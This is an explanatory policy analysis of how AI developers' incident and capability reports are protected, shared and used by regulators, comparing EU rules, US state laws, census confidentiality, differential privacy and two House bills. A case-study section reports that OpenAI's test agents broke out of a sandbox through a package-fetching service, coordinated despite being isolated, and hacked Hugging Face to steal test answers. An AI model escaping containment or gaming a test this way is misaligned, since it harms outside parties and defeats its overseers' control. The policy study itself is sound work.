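The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. Most of the detail is in a code of practice that companies may sign to show that they comply. Signatories give the AI Office a report on each model when they put it on the market, describing its capabilities, the risks they assessed and the safeguards they chose. This report comes closer than anything required by American law to a compulsory report of dangerous capabilities, and it names the model and its maker.

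The AI Office also supervises these companies. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum is $300 million, compared with $1 million for a violation in California. In the reporting model, fines this large raise both the penalty for concealment and the loss from reporting, because the office can base a case on what a company has told it.

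Article 78 of the act requires officials to keep what they learn confidential. It protects trade secrets and other intellectual property, and it lets officials request only data that is strictly necessary for assessing risk and exercising their powers. But confidentiality under the article is also meant to protect inspections, investigations, and criminal and administrative proceedings. The article therefore keeps information secret partly to help enforcement, and it doesn't bar officials from using that information to enforce the law. This resembles American tax law, under which the agency that collects the information also enforces the law.

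Reports can also leave Europe. Arnold and Llerena note that Article 78(5) allows the Commission and member states to share information with countries that have signed confidentiality agreements, and they recommend that the United States use this provision. A developer would then have to consider what American regulators might do with a report it filed in Brussels.

Companies will probably write one report for several governments. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues offer a single standard for internal-use reports that would satisfy SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU code. They suggest giving some details, such as signs that an employee might misuse a model, only to regulators. A shared standard would save work, but a company that sends the same text to three governments is protected only to the extent that the least protective government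 protects it.

### Voluntary access for governments

President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 invites developers to consult the government about powerful new models and to give it access to them for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, based on a classified test of their hacking abilities. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* says the order calls for protections covering confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, nondisclosure and "use". The order also rules out treating the scheme as a compulsory licence.

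The word "use" could provide a real firewall or little protection, depending on the framework that agencies wrote to carry out the order. The White House discussed that framework with OpenAI and Anthropic but does not plan to publish it, according to Semafor. Participating companies can presumably read their own terms, but Congress cannot tell whether the government has followed them, so it might never learn of a breach it would want to remedy.

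A Semafor columnist argues that the scheme's main value is giving the government early knowledge of new AI capabilities, including offensive cyber capabilities. A developer might object more to the government using its reports this way than to a fine, and a rule that only barred using reports for enforcement would not prevent it.

The order also tells the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, including by using AI agents to obtain data unlawfully. Federal computer-crime law generally requires intent, so a test that went wrong by accident would probably not qualify. But a company would want its lawyers to be sure of that before it described such an accident to federal officials.

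A president can revoke an executive order at any time, as happened to the order behind one plan for collecting AI reports. In October 2023 President Biden's order used the Defense Production Act to require reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that the state laws later adopted the same threshold. In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed quarterly surveys to collect the information, including safety test results. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, before the bureau had finished the rule.

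Those surveys would have had their own confidentiality rule. The Defense Production Act forbids officials to disclose information that a company has asked them to keep confidential, unless the president decides that withholding it would harm national defence. An official who breaks the rule can go to prison for up to a year. But the rule covers only disclosure and does not mention use. The bureau that would have run the surveys also enforces export controls, so it could have used a developer's answers to open a case without disclosing them.

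#### Testing bodies that cannot punish

The Commerce Department's testing centre and Britain's AI Security Institute both examine models under agreements with developers. Neither can fine a company or block a release, so a developer that shows them an alarming result is not handing it directly to a regulator. As with pilots who report to NASA, this probably helps explain why every major American developer agreed to take part in federal testing.

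This independence is fragile because it depends on how governments have arranged their offices. No statute comparable to section 9 of the census law stops the American centre from passing what it learns to the Commerce Department's export-control officials or the White House. The Bureau of Mines was not a regulator either, yet it eventually yielded to pressure from the attorney general despite its promise of confidentiality. A testing body without enforcement powers avoids the most obvious conflict of interest, but a developer still needs to know who can give the testers orders.

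### What a private evaluator may reveal

Developers can instead show their models to a private group such as METR, which has strict rules for protecting confidential information. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest levels, only the researchers working on an evaluation know which unreleased model they have, and even among themselves they call it by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". Staff may not use nonpublic information when commenting on a developer. They also must not confirm that they lack access to a model, since a listener could work out by elimination which models they do have.

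The policy contains something close to a use restriction, because it stops METR staff from using what they learned in an evaluation to criticise a company in public. But it binds only METR. No privilege protects METR's files, and an attorney general could subpoena them.

Developers may also want a say in what an evaluator publishes. A company might show an evaluator internal data on how fast its models are improving, then insist that the public report omit the most informative evidence because rivals could learn from it.

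In the reporting model, that reason is part of r, the harm from rivals and publicity, so a ban on enforcement would not change the company's decision. Confidentiality would help, because the evaluator could still see the evidence and publish a conclusion. But outsiders would have to trust the evaluator's judgement, and a government that wanted to check it would need its own access.

### What the laws would have revealed about the Hugging Face attack

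In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents built on two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model. Its researchers had turned off the safeguards that normally block dangerous cyber activity and confined the agents to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no internet access. Arnold and Llerena recount that the agents used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to steal the answers to the test. Narayan adds that the agents were supposed to be isolated from one another but found a way to communicate and coordinated the attack.

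The public learned of the attack from its victim, Hugging Face, which disclosed the breach on July 16 and described "tens of thousands of automated actions", according to Fortune's *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026). OpenAI announced five days later that its models were responsible.

Even so, the attack may not have been a critical safety incident under any of the three state laws. Nobody was hurt, and the damage was nowhere near $1 billion, which rules out the categories that depend on harm. That leaves deception of the developer, which has three conditions:

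- **The models used deceptive techniques against OpenAI to get around its controls.** Arnold and Llerena think this is arguable, since the agents may simply have used every available means to complete the task.
- **The test was not designed to elicit that behaviour.** This was probably true, because OpenAI wanted to measure hacking inside the sandbox and had not planned an attack on a real company.
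- **The incident showed materially increased catastrophic risk.** Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest condition to meet, given the limited damage.

They may be too doubtful about catastrophic risk. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reported that some safety experts took the attack as a sign that OpenAI's models had reached the "critical" level of cyber capability, and the laws list an unsupervised cyberattack among the causes of catastrophe. But a company that preferred to stay silent could have defended its decision on any of the three conditions. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, called the law's failure to cover the attack a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

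A compulsory report would have added little to what the public already knew. The states require only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether the event involved internal use. If OpenAI had discovered its models' role on July 21, its report to California would have been due on August 5, two weeks after its public statement. If the New York and Illinois laws had been in force, their deadlines would have fallen on July 24.

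Much of what officials needed to know lies outside these requirements. Arnold and Llerena list questions such as how hard the sandbox was to escape, how long OpenAI took to notice, whether it had seen earlier warning signs, and when it planned to resume testing. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reported that Hugging Face's chief executive asked OpenAI to release the details of the hack for others to study. OpenAI promised to provide a technical report after its own review. New York's office could eventually require such answers, because Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* authorises it to write rules on information that developers must provide after an incident.

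The EU's code fits the attack better. It lists serious cybersecurity breaches among the incidents to report, with a first report due within five days. But its duties apply mainly to models that a company is putting on the European market, and most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI had kept internal.

OpenAI received the detailed questions by another route, a subpoena from California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, which CBS News reported in *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. On November 16, Bonta sued the company, alleging that its lack of safeguards had led to the hack, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026).

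A firewall around incident reports would not have prevented the lawsuit, because Hugging Face had already made the attack public and Bonta could demand OpenAI's records directly. The risk of enforcement also did not turn OpenAI against reporting. In August it asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). By then it had little to hide about this incident, and a stricter law would also bind its competitors.

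The lawsuit matters more for accidents that nobody outside the company has noticed. Suppose another developer's agents escape from a test, reach the internet and do no visible damage before staff shut them down. The state laws probably do not require a report. If the developer volunteers one, nothing prevents the attorney general from using it. The developer also knows that California recently sued a company less than four months after the company admitted a similar failure.

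## Can reports from a few labs be published as anonymous statistics?

Exact yearly counts from about five leading AI developers will often identify one of them, at least to its rivals. Statistical agencies can promise anonymity because thousands of companies answer a typical business survey, and because the agencies withhold any total that reveals too much. With five labs, following the same rules would mean withholding many of the useful numbers. Governments could still publish broad findings and technical lessons without naming anyone.

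A published table that reveals what a lab reported can discourage reporting even if nobody breaches the firewall around the original reports. In the reporting model, such a table raises r, the harm from rivals and publicity.

### How agencies decide which totals are safe

Section 9 of the census law bans identifying a company. Sullivan explains in a Census Bureau paper that this also rules out any summary table from which a reader could work out detailed information about one respondent. If a county has a single sugar refinery, the county's total for sugar refining is that company's figure. If it has two, each company can subtract its own figure from the total to get the other's. A common rule therefore withholds totals based on fewer than three companies.

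Three or more companies may still be too few if one or two of them dominate the total. For the economic census, the bureau addresses this with the p-percent rule (Wang 2015). Staff subtract the two largest contributions from the total. If the remainder is less than p% of the largest contribution, the total is unsafe to publish.

Suppose five labs report 40, 30, 10, 3 and 2 incidents in a year, and p is 20. The total is 85, and removing the two largest contributions leaves 15. The office can publish the total because 15 is more than 8, which is 20% of the largest contribution, 40.

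Now suppose the labs report 40, 30, 4, 2 and 1. The total is 77 and the remainder is only 7, so the total fails the rule. The second lab could subtract its own 30 from 77 and estimate the largest lab's count at 47, within 18% of the true figure. In the earlier case the same subtraction gives 55, almost 38% too high. The rule ensures that even the best-placed rival, working only from the total and its own figure, would be wrong by at least p%.

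Withholding one number may not be enough, because a reader can often recover it by subtracting the other entries from a published total. Agencies then have to withhold some safe numbers as well. Wang counts about 1 million unsafe figures in each of the economic census's 18 sectors, not including the safe ones withheld to protect them. The economic census remains useful because it has so many other figures, but a table covering five labs could lose nearly all of its entries.

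The p-percent rule also protects only the size of a company's figure and doesn't hide that the company has one. Everyone knows that a paper mill has sales, but a lab may want to hide that it had any incident at all. If the published total were 1, the lab responsible would learn that its rivals had reported nothing, and each rival would know that one of four other labs had a problem. The rule would block that total and any other total that came from only one or two labs, but it would allow a total of zero, which reveals that every lab reported no incidents.

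### Adding random noise

An agency can instead publish every figure after changing it slightly at random. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much the published result can reveal about any one contributor. Changing one lab's answer can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, where the parameter ε (epsilon) sets how strict the limit is. When ε is 1, that factor is about 2.7.

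Suppose a government asks five labs whether they have found that a model can carry out a certain attack, and two say yes. One lab's answer can change the count by at most 1, so the government adds noise from a Laplace distribution, a symmetrical curve with a sharp peak at zero, with a scale of 1/ε. At ε = 1 the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4, so the published figure could easily be 0.6 or 3.4 instead of 2. The same noise would hardly matter in a survey of 5,000 households, but here the count cannot exceed 5.

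The table shows results for other settings. The last column assumes that a rival knows every other lab's answer and initially thinks there is a 50% chance that this lab said yes.

| ε | Standard deviation of the noise | Chance that the rounded count is right | Highest the rival's 50% suspicion can rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 14 | 5% | 52% |
| 1 | 1.4 | 39% | 73% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 78% | 95% |
| 5 | 0.3 | 92% | 99% |

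No value of ε gives both a reliable count and good protection. Publishing repeated counts makes this worse because the privacy losses add up. Ten separate counts at ε = 1 have a combined ε of up to 10.

Incident totals need even more noise, because one lab can contribute many incidents. If a lab could report up to 40, hiding its whole contribution at ε = 1 would require adding noise with a standard deviation of about 57 to a total of 77. Desfontaines's *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* describes a standard remedy called contribution bounding, which limits how much each contributor can add. A cap of five incidents per lab would cut the standard deviation to about 7. But it would also cut the total from 77 to 17, mostly by discarding incidents from the two labs that had the most.

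### The 2026 ban on noise

The Census Bureau adopted differential privacy for the detailed 2020 census results because its older method had failed. From 1990 to 2010 it had relied mainly on swapping records between similar households nearby. Internal tests then showed that someone could reidentify more than 52 million people in the 2010 census by linking its records to commercial data, according to the Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *“Data Privacy” Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026). Desfontaines, a privacy researcher who favours differential privacy, says the bureau chose it because it kept the data more useful than any other option that stopped such attacks. Many data users disagreed, and Alabama sued to block it.

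On June 4, 2026, the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) banned noise from all statistics that the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis publish. Under the order, the agencies should prefer coarsening (rounding, grouping or giving ranges) and suppress figures only as a last resort. A department spokesperson said indiscriminate use of noise had undermined confidence in the statistics, but did not respond when NPR asked for examples, according to Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026).

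Section 9 still applies, so the bureau must now protect respondents by publishing less. Most economic indicators already relied on suppression and will not change. The Quarterly Financial Report, the company survey that Congress moved from the FTC, will go back to suppression, according to the Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026). The bureau is still looking for a way to protect County Business Patterns, which gives local figures on businesses. The bureau expects to finish converting the American Community Survey, its large yearly household survey, by 2029. By August the survey's one-year figures faced an indefinite delay, according to the Association of Public Data Users' *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products” (DAO 216-26)* (2026).

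Accounts differ on how much data will disappear. Hart (2026), in *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality*, reports that bureau leaders told a statistics conference in August that they were not discontinuing any products. Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* (2026), citing notes from people at the same session, says officials confirmed they would stop publishing entire data sets. Hart's account is somewhat stronger because Hart attended the session, but a product can keep its name after losing many of its tables. Both accounts suggest that small groups will lose the most detail.

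The ban does little direct harm to AI reporting, since adding noise works badly with only five labs anyway. The precedent is more worrying, because the department used an internal order, without Congress, to change how the bureau protects answers that people and companies had already given.

### The reports planned in California and Congress

From January 1, 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The section that requires this, reproduced by Counsel Stack, does not define "anonymized" or set a minimum number of developers behind a published figure. It does require the office to leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. That list does not include a developer's reputation, so its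 protection depends on how the office interprets "anonymized."

The yearly report goes to the legislature and the governor. The public will probably see it too, because the public-records exemption covers individual incident reports and does not mention the yearly one.

The first edition may include few reports. On August 10, 2026, an official from the office told legislators that OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. If the total is zero, readers will not know whether labs had no qualifying incidents or failed to report them. At the same hearing, the chair of the Assembly's privacy committee said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. Legislators could ask to see the underlying reports, but CalMatters (2025) noted that officials may redact what they pass on.

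If the published total were one or two, readers would try to guess which companies were involved. When KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* appeared in July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed containment failures. Readers would attribute an anonymous incident to one of those two, and they could easily be wrong, because the best-known incident did not count under the law and the office may also review reports from members of the public. A company that had disclosed its failures could therefore be blamed for an incident at a company that had not.

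The federal FRONTIER bill would require a similar report to Congress and the president by January 1, 2028, and every year after that. The House text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) counts loss of control and unauthorised access to model weights even if nobody is hurt, so it would probably lead to more reported incidents than California's law and make the totals somewhat safer to publish. But it would also have officials publish a list of registered large developers, so readers would know whom to suspect.

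The office that wrote the report would be in the Commerce Department but outside the two bureaus that the noise ban covers, so it could add noise. However, the order also describes any use of noise as inconsistent with the department's policies.

### What an AI office could publish instead

Broad categories are probably the best option for warnings. An office could say that at least one lab has found that its model could attack power grids, without saying how many. Grid operators would learn most of what they need, since one such model is enough to threaten them. The statement would conceal which lab it was as long as several labs could plausibly have built such a model, but it would work less well if everyone knew that one company was far ahead.

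Britain's AI Security Institute already publishes something similar, based on its own tests instead of companies' reports. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of evaluations and presents selected aggregate results to show how quickly abilities are improving. The institute has tested more than 30 models. That is a better basis for anonymous statistics than five companies, although a few companies may have built most of the models. A reader who follows public benchmarks might also guess who made the strongest model at a given date.

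Pooling several years of data works only when different labs have the most incidents in different years. If the labs reported 40, 30, 4, 2 and 1 incidents in each of three years, the pooled remainder would be 21, below the limit of 24, so the total would still fail. California's office also has to report every year on the incidents reviewed since its last report, so it could not wait for three years of data.

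Delaying publication makes exposure less harmful, because the developer may have fixed the problem or retired the model by the time the figure appears, but it does not hide who reported the incident. It also makes the information less useful. The British institute found that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months. At that rate, performance in those areas would increase eightfold over a two-year delay. Delay therefore works better for studies of how well labs handle incidents than for warnings about what models can do.

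Written lessons can be useful without any numbers. OpenAI's agents escaped their sandbox through an internal service that fetched software packages from the internet. An office could have told every lab to treat such services as a possible escape route. Before the attack became public, that advice would not have revealed which lab was involved. The office would still have had to make sure the advice did not help attackers exploit an unpatched flaw. NASA publishes lessons from pilots' reports in much the same way. California's office might hesitate to do this with a single incident, because the law specifies "aggregated" information.

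Vetted researchers could learn more by working with the named reports in a secure facility, as outside researchers already do with census data. The Association of Public Data Users complains that such facilities are costly and hard for rural communities to reach, but that matters less for AI, where a few specialists might be enough. Any tables the researchers published would face the same disclosure limits as the government's. But they could check whether one lab kept making the same mistake and publish the lesson without naming the lab.

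Government-run access would also stop a company from setting the terms of an investigation into itself. Mission Local reported that when METR and Redwood Research studied the OpenAI incident, OpenAI limited them to the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. California could not open its files to such a team, because the law does not list independent researchers as recipients.

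## Should reports of dangerous capabilities be kept from enforcers?

Officials who can contain a dangerous model need the developer's report, including the developer's name. There are still good reasons to bar anyone from using that report to punish the developer, as long as enforcers can build a case from other evidence. Two US House bills from the summer of 2026 take opposite approaches. The AI Incident Reporting Act would stop governments from using a report in an enforcement action against the company that filed it. The FRONTIER Act would let state attorneys general receive the reports and sue.

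Neither bill had become law by early December 2026. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act (H.R. 9477) on June 25 (PYMNTS, *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, 2026). Two Democrats signed on in late August, and the bill had received no votes by then (PolicyRisk legislative tracker, *AI Incident Reporting Act*). Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on July 23 with five cosponsors from both parties (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). One cosponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee to take up the bill in September and to add rules on containing models after the attack on Hugging Face (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

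House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). That same week, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described consensus as elusive and President Trump as still opposed to regulation. Both bills will lapse if they don't pass before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Their sponsors could reintroduce them, so the drafting still matters.

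### What the AI Incident Reporting Act would protect

State AI laws do not require a prompt report when a developer merely discovers that its model can do something dangerous. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would give a developer seven days to tell the secretary of commerce once it knew, or reasonably believed, that a model could materially help someone make a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon or attack important computer systems. Developers would also have to report theft of model weights, attempts by a model to escape human control, and near misses in which only luck prevented serious harm.

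The reporting duty applies only to models that the secretary has designated, under rules due within 180 days. If the Commerce Department designated models by name, a lab could test a new one and owe no report until the department had heard of it. Designating models by capability would close that gap, but the lab would then have to judge whether its model qualified.

The bill would exempt reports from federal and state public-records laws. Nobody could use a report as evidence against the developer that filed it, or obtain it through discovery, in any civil, criminal or administrative case. This privilege extends to material "created for the sole purpose of preparing or submitting such a report", which would include drafts. A separate clause bars federal, state and local governments from using the reported information to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action against it. The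 bill does not, however, give the developer immunity for the underlying conduct.

The secretary may share a report with other federal agencies, including intelligence and law enforcement agencies, but these limits also apply to them. No such law backed the Bureau of Mines' promise to oil companies when the attorney general sought its files.

This arrangement does not cover Congress. The secretary would have to inform ten congressional leaders within 48 hours about any report of an imminent or ongoing risk. The restrictions that travel with the information bind agencies, and the bill's definition of an agency leaves out Congress. A leader who described the report in a speech on the House floor would have constitutional protection against prosecution and lawsuits. In the reporting model, the possibility of such a speech raises r, the harm from rivals and publicity.

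The bill also protects only the developer. A prosecutor could apparently use the company's report against the executive who signed it or the researcher whose mistake it described. Those people would write the report and might leave out their own part in what happened.

### Where that protection runs out

Under the bill's largest exception, the use restriction cannot limit a federal agency's use of reported information to "respond to, mitigate, or prevent a risk" to national security or public safety. Most reportable events are such risks by definition, so the exception covers nearly every important report. An order restricting a model would be regulation, which the bill forbids, but it would also be risk prevention, so the exception would prevail.

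The ban would therefore mainly protect developers from penalties for past conduct, and even that protection is uncertain. An agency could argue that fining one careless lab prevents future risks by deterring other labs. A court would probably reject this argument, because accepting it would leave almost nothing banned, but a company's lawyers would still have to mention that a court might accept it.

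The exception gives agencies no new powers, so the Commerce Department would have to rely on another law to restrict a model. Export control law, which the department already enforces, is an obvious candidate.

#### Leads

The bill preserves liability that the authorities can establish from information "obtained independently of the report". It leaves unclear whether evidence counts as independent if investigators looked for it only because of the report. Suppose a report mentions that a lab switched off a safeguard in March, and an investigator who reads it subpoenas the lab's March emails. The investigator has arguably used the report to bring an enforcement action. The government would answer that the emails existed before the report and prove the violation without it.

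Criminal law has a stricter rule for witnesses whom the government compels to testify. In *Kastigar v. United States* (1972), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors may not use such testimony or anything derived from it, and that they must prove their evidence came from an independent source. The bill does not assign that burden of proof to anyone.

A strict rule can also make it hard to prosecute wrongdoing. Oliver North, a White House aide in the Iran-Contra affair, gave televised testimony to Congress under a grant of immunity. A federal appeals court threw out his convictions in 1990 because that testimony might have influenced witnesses at his trial. Under an equally strict rule, an AI developer could put every embarrassing fact it knew into a report and then argue that any later case was tainted. Congress could avoid this by declaring that records a company would have kept anyway always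 count as independent evidence, while barring investigators from using the report to decide which records to demand. That restriction on investigators would be hard to enforce unless different people handled the reports and the investigations.

#### Copies, logs and lies

The privilege applies in an "action" or "proceeding" against the developer. An investigator who demands the developer's own copy before filing a case could argue that no proceeding has begun. The 1962 amendment to census law was less open to this argument because it made retained copies immune from legal process altogether.

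The secretary could also subpoena a developer's test logs to check that its reports are complete. The use restriction covers information "submitted under this section", and a court might decide that logs a company was compelled to hand over were not "submitted". The logs would then be unprotected, and the department could pass them to prosecutors.

On the other hand, the bill may make it too hard to prosecute developers for false reports. The secretary may use a report to enforce the reporting duty, with penalties of up to $2 million for each day of a violation. But a prosecution under the general federal law against false statements would not count as enforcing the bill, and the bill's ban on using reports as evidence covers criminal cases. A developer that knowingly filed a false report could therefore face a large civil penalty, but prosecutors might be unable to show the report to a jury.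 Census law and CIPSEA both make an exception for prosecuting false answers.

#### Officials who break the rules

The bill has no penalties aimed at officials who misuse a report, and it gives the developer no right to damages. A general federal law makes it a crime for officials to disclose trade secrets without authority, punishable by up to a year in prison, but it doesn't cover an official who uses a trade secret without disclosing it. A developer could ask a judge to exclude the report from a case, but would have little recourse if an investigator had used it as a lead and never mentioned it.

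The bill also sets no date for deleting reports, so the secretary could keep a developer's description of its most dangerous model indefinitely.

### What the FRONTIER Act would let enforcers do

The FRONTIER Act does not limit the use of reports against the developers that file them. Its closest provision requires a new Commerce Department official, the under secretary for AI security, to restrict reports to staff with a specific need to know. As in California, an official preparing a penalty case could claim to need the information.

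State attorneys general could opt in to receive everything that developers submit through the bill's reporting channels. This includes incident reports and summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use, which are normally due every three months. An attorney general who had opted in could sue for up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting separately. As in California, a large developer can break the law by failing to follow its own safety framework, so a candid summary could help prove a case against it.

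The bill would replace state laws on AI incident reporting, transparency and auditing. The office of Congressman Jay Obernolte presents this as a way to prevent a patchwork of state rules. But the bill would keep state laws that do not single out AI developers, so an attorney general could also use a federal report in a consumer-protection case, for example.

Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to assess their safety practices at least every six months. The US attorney general could demand the unredacted assessment and the material behind it. The organization could also refer violations directly to federal and state attorneys general.

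The bill also exempts verification reports from freedom-of-information requests, but not incident reports. To withhold those, officials would have to rely on the general exemption for commercial secrets. The bill names no health agency or infrastructure operator as a recipient. Under the current House of Representatives text, a warning about a biological weapon would have a clearer route to a state prosecutor than to a public health official.

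The bill does put strict procedures around its most drastic power. The secretary of commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would usually last up to 45 days, and a final order 90 days, with renewals only on new findings. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, and could ask for a hearing at which the secretary would have to justify the order. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk.

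These procedures in the FRONTIER Act restrict how officials may use their power. They reduce L, the loss from reporting, because a developer knows how an order would work and when it would expire. Moran's bill has no such procedures and instead restricts what officials may do with information.

### One finding under three rules

Suppose a very large lab finishes testing an unreleased model on March 1. The tests show that the model gives people with modest training real help toward making a biological weapon. While reviewing its logs, the lab discovers that for 20 days some employees used the model without the screening the lab had promised in its published safety framework. Nobody has been hurt and nobody has stolen the model. Assume each law is in force and covers the model.

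Under Moran's bill, the report is due on March 8. It would probably have to mention the missing screening, because developers must include known safeguard failures. The secretary could share the report with intelligence agencies and federal biodefence officials, and would have to inform the ten congressional leaders within 48 hours if the risk were imminent or ongoing. Officials could inspect the safeguards or restrict the model if another law gave them the power, but they could not use the report to penalise the lab for the 20 days.

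The lab would have a strong reason to meet the deadline. If it hid the finding for a year, the maximum penalty would be $730 million. Even with a 20% chance of discovery, the expected penalty would be up to $146 million, though the secretary must consider mitigating factors and would probably impose less.

But the lab would also have to send California a summary of the same assessment, and Moran's bill leaves that state requirement in place. California's copy would have none of the federal protections, so the state's attorney general could read about the missing screening there and claim to have obtained the information independently. For the firewall to work, Congress would have to override the state reporting requirements, as the FRONTIER Act does, or extend the protection to matching state reports.

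**Under the FRONTIER Act**, the lab might not have to report for months. Like the state laws, the bill does not count the discovery of a capability as a critical safety incident, so its 72-hour deadline would not apply. If the lab had sent its last risk summary on February 28, the next would be due at the end of May. (If it released the model earlier, it would have to publish its risk assessments and their results, with redactions.)

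The verification organisation could report the finding sooner. If it learned of the finding and decided that its last favourable assessment no longer held, it would have seven days to tell the under secretary. If it saw an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer it to the secretary within 72 hours. A smaller lab with the same finding would have no verification organisation.

Once the summary arrived, an attorney general could seek up to $20 million for the 20 days without screening, and the secretary could suspend the model. The lab would have to mention the danger, but it would have a strong incentive to describe the screening failure vaguely or leave it out.

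Under a census-style rule, the lab would answer a compulsory survey from a statistical office. The office's staff would see the lab's full answers but could not tell anyone which lab had the dangerous model. They could publish an anonymous warning, but they could not tell biodefence officials about the model or help the lab secure it. The rule would let the lab answer frankly, but its answers would do almost nothing to reduce the danger.

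| | Moran's bill | FRONTIER Act | Census-style rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| **When the government learns** | Within 7 days | Up to about 3 months, or within days through a verification organisation | When the survey is due |
| **Who can read the report** | Commerce and other federal agencies; ten congressional leaders hear of urgent risks | Commerce, and state attorneys general who opt in | Sworn statistical staff |
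| **Can officials act on the danger?** | Yes, if another law gives them the power | Yes, by emergency order | No |
| **Can they use the report to punish the missing screening?** | No | Yes, up to $20 million | No |
| **What the lab expects** | Possible restrictions; some risk that the report becomes a lead | Possible suspension and a lawsuit | Almost no consequences |

Moran's bill gives the best result for this finding, mainly because it covers reports of dangerous capabilities. The FRONTIER Act could come much closer to that result by adding dangerous capabilities to its list of reportable incidents, whether or not it also kept the reports from enforcers.

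### Objections and replies

**A report is useful only if it names the model.** This objection defeats a census-style rule, but it is much weaker against a use restriction, which lets officials read the name and act on it. Because they can still act, protection from punishment may offer a lab little when its findings are most serious. If the lab in the example expects its model to earn $5 million a day, a 90-day suspension would cost it $450 million, compared with a maximum fine of $20 million. Moran's bill removes the risk of the fine but not the risk of suspension. Even a 10% chance of suspension would mean an expected loss of $45 million, more than twice the maximum fine.

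The real difference may be smaller. A responsible lab would hold back a model like this while it added safeguards, so a suspension would hurt it only by causing any further delay. A company can also predict and plan for a suspension that has a hearing and an end date. Still, the calculation suggests that fair procedures for restricting models could encourage more candor about the most dangerous ones than a ban on using reports in penalty cases would. The ban matters more for embarrassing details such as the missing screening, which officials need to prevent the next failure.

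A firewall can protect a negligent lab, which could keep reporting its failures without penalty. Moran's bill addresses this by allowing penalties based on independent evidence, but someone has to find that evidence. The bill lets the secretary inspect records only to check compliance with the reporting duty, and it does not protect employees who come forward. The FRONTIER Act does not protect them either.

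A firewall therefore needs to be paired with a second source of information, such as regular audits, protected whistleblowers or a safety regulator with its own inspectors. If Congress were unwilling to create any of these, it would be safer to let enforcers see the reports but to reduce the penalties for what companies admit in them.

**A government that knows about a danger has to act.** If officials read that a model can help make a biological weapon but left it alone because of a promise to the developer, and people then died, no government could defend that choice. Most would break the promise instead, and developers know they would.

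It would be better to promise less. The law could list the protective steps that officials may take, such as warning potential targets, inspecting safeguards and temporarily suspending a model. It could also specify that a penalty for past conduct never counts as preventing a risk. Moran's exception has the right aim, but its wording doesn't make clear to developers which actions count as protection and which count as punishment.

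Moran's bill requires the secretary to inform Congress, and the FRONTIER Act requires the under secretary to review each developer's report, but both bills let the government choose whether to respond.

**Victims lose evidence.** If the lab released its model with weak safeguards and someone used it in an attack, the victims' families might sue. The March 8 report would show what the lab knew and when, but under Moran's bill the families could not use it. This would be a serious loss, because the lab's knowledge of the danger could decide the case.

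Victims could still demand the test results, emails and meeting notes, since the lab did not create those solely to prepare its report. But Moran's bill does not require developers to keep those records. Requiring developers to keep them for, say, ten years would give victims most of the evidence that the privilege takes away.

Preserving the original records is a better compromise than having Congress lift the privilege whenever someone dies or suffers serious injury. Lifting it would help the victims of a disaster but weaken developers' incentive to report future dangers, because the exception would apply to the findings they most fear reporting.

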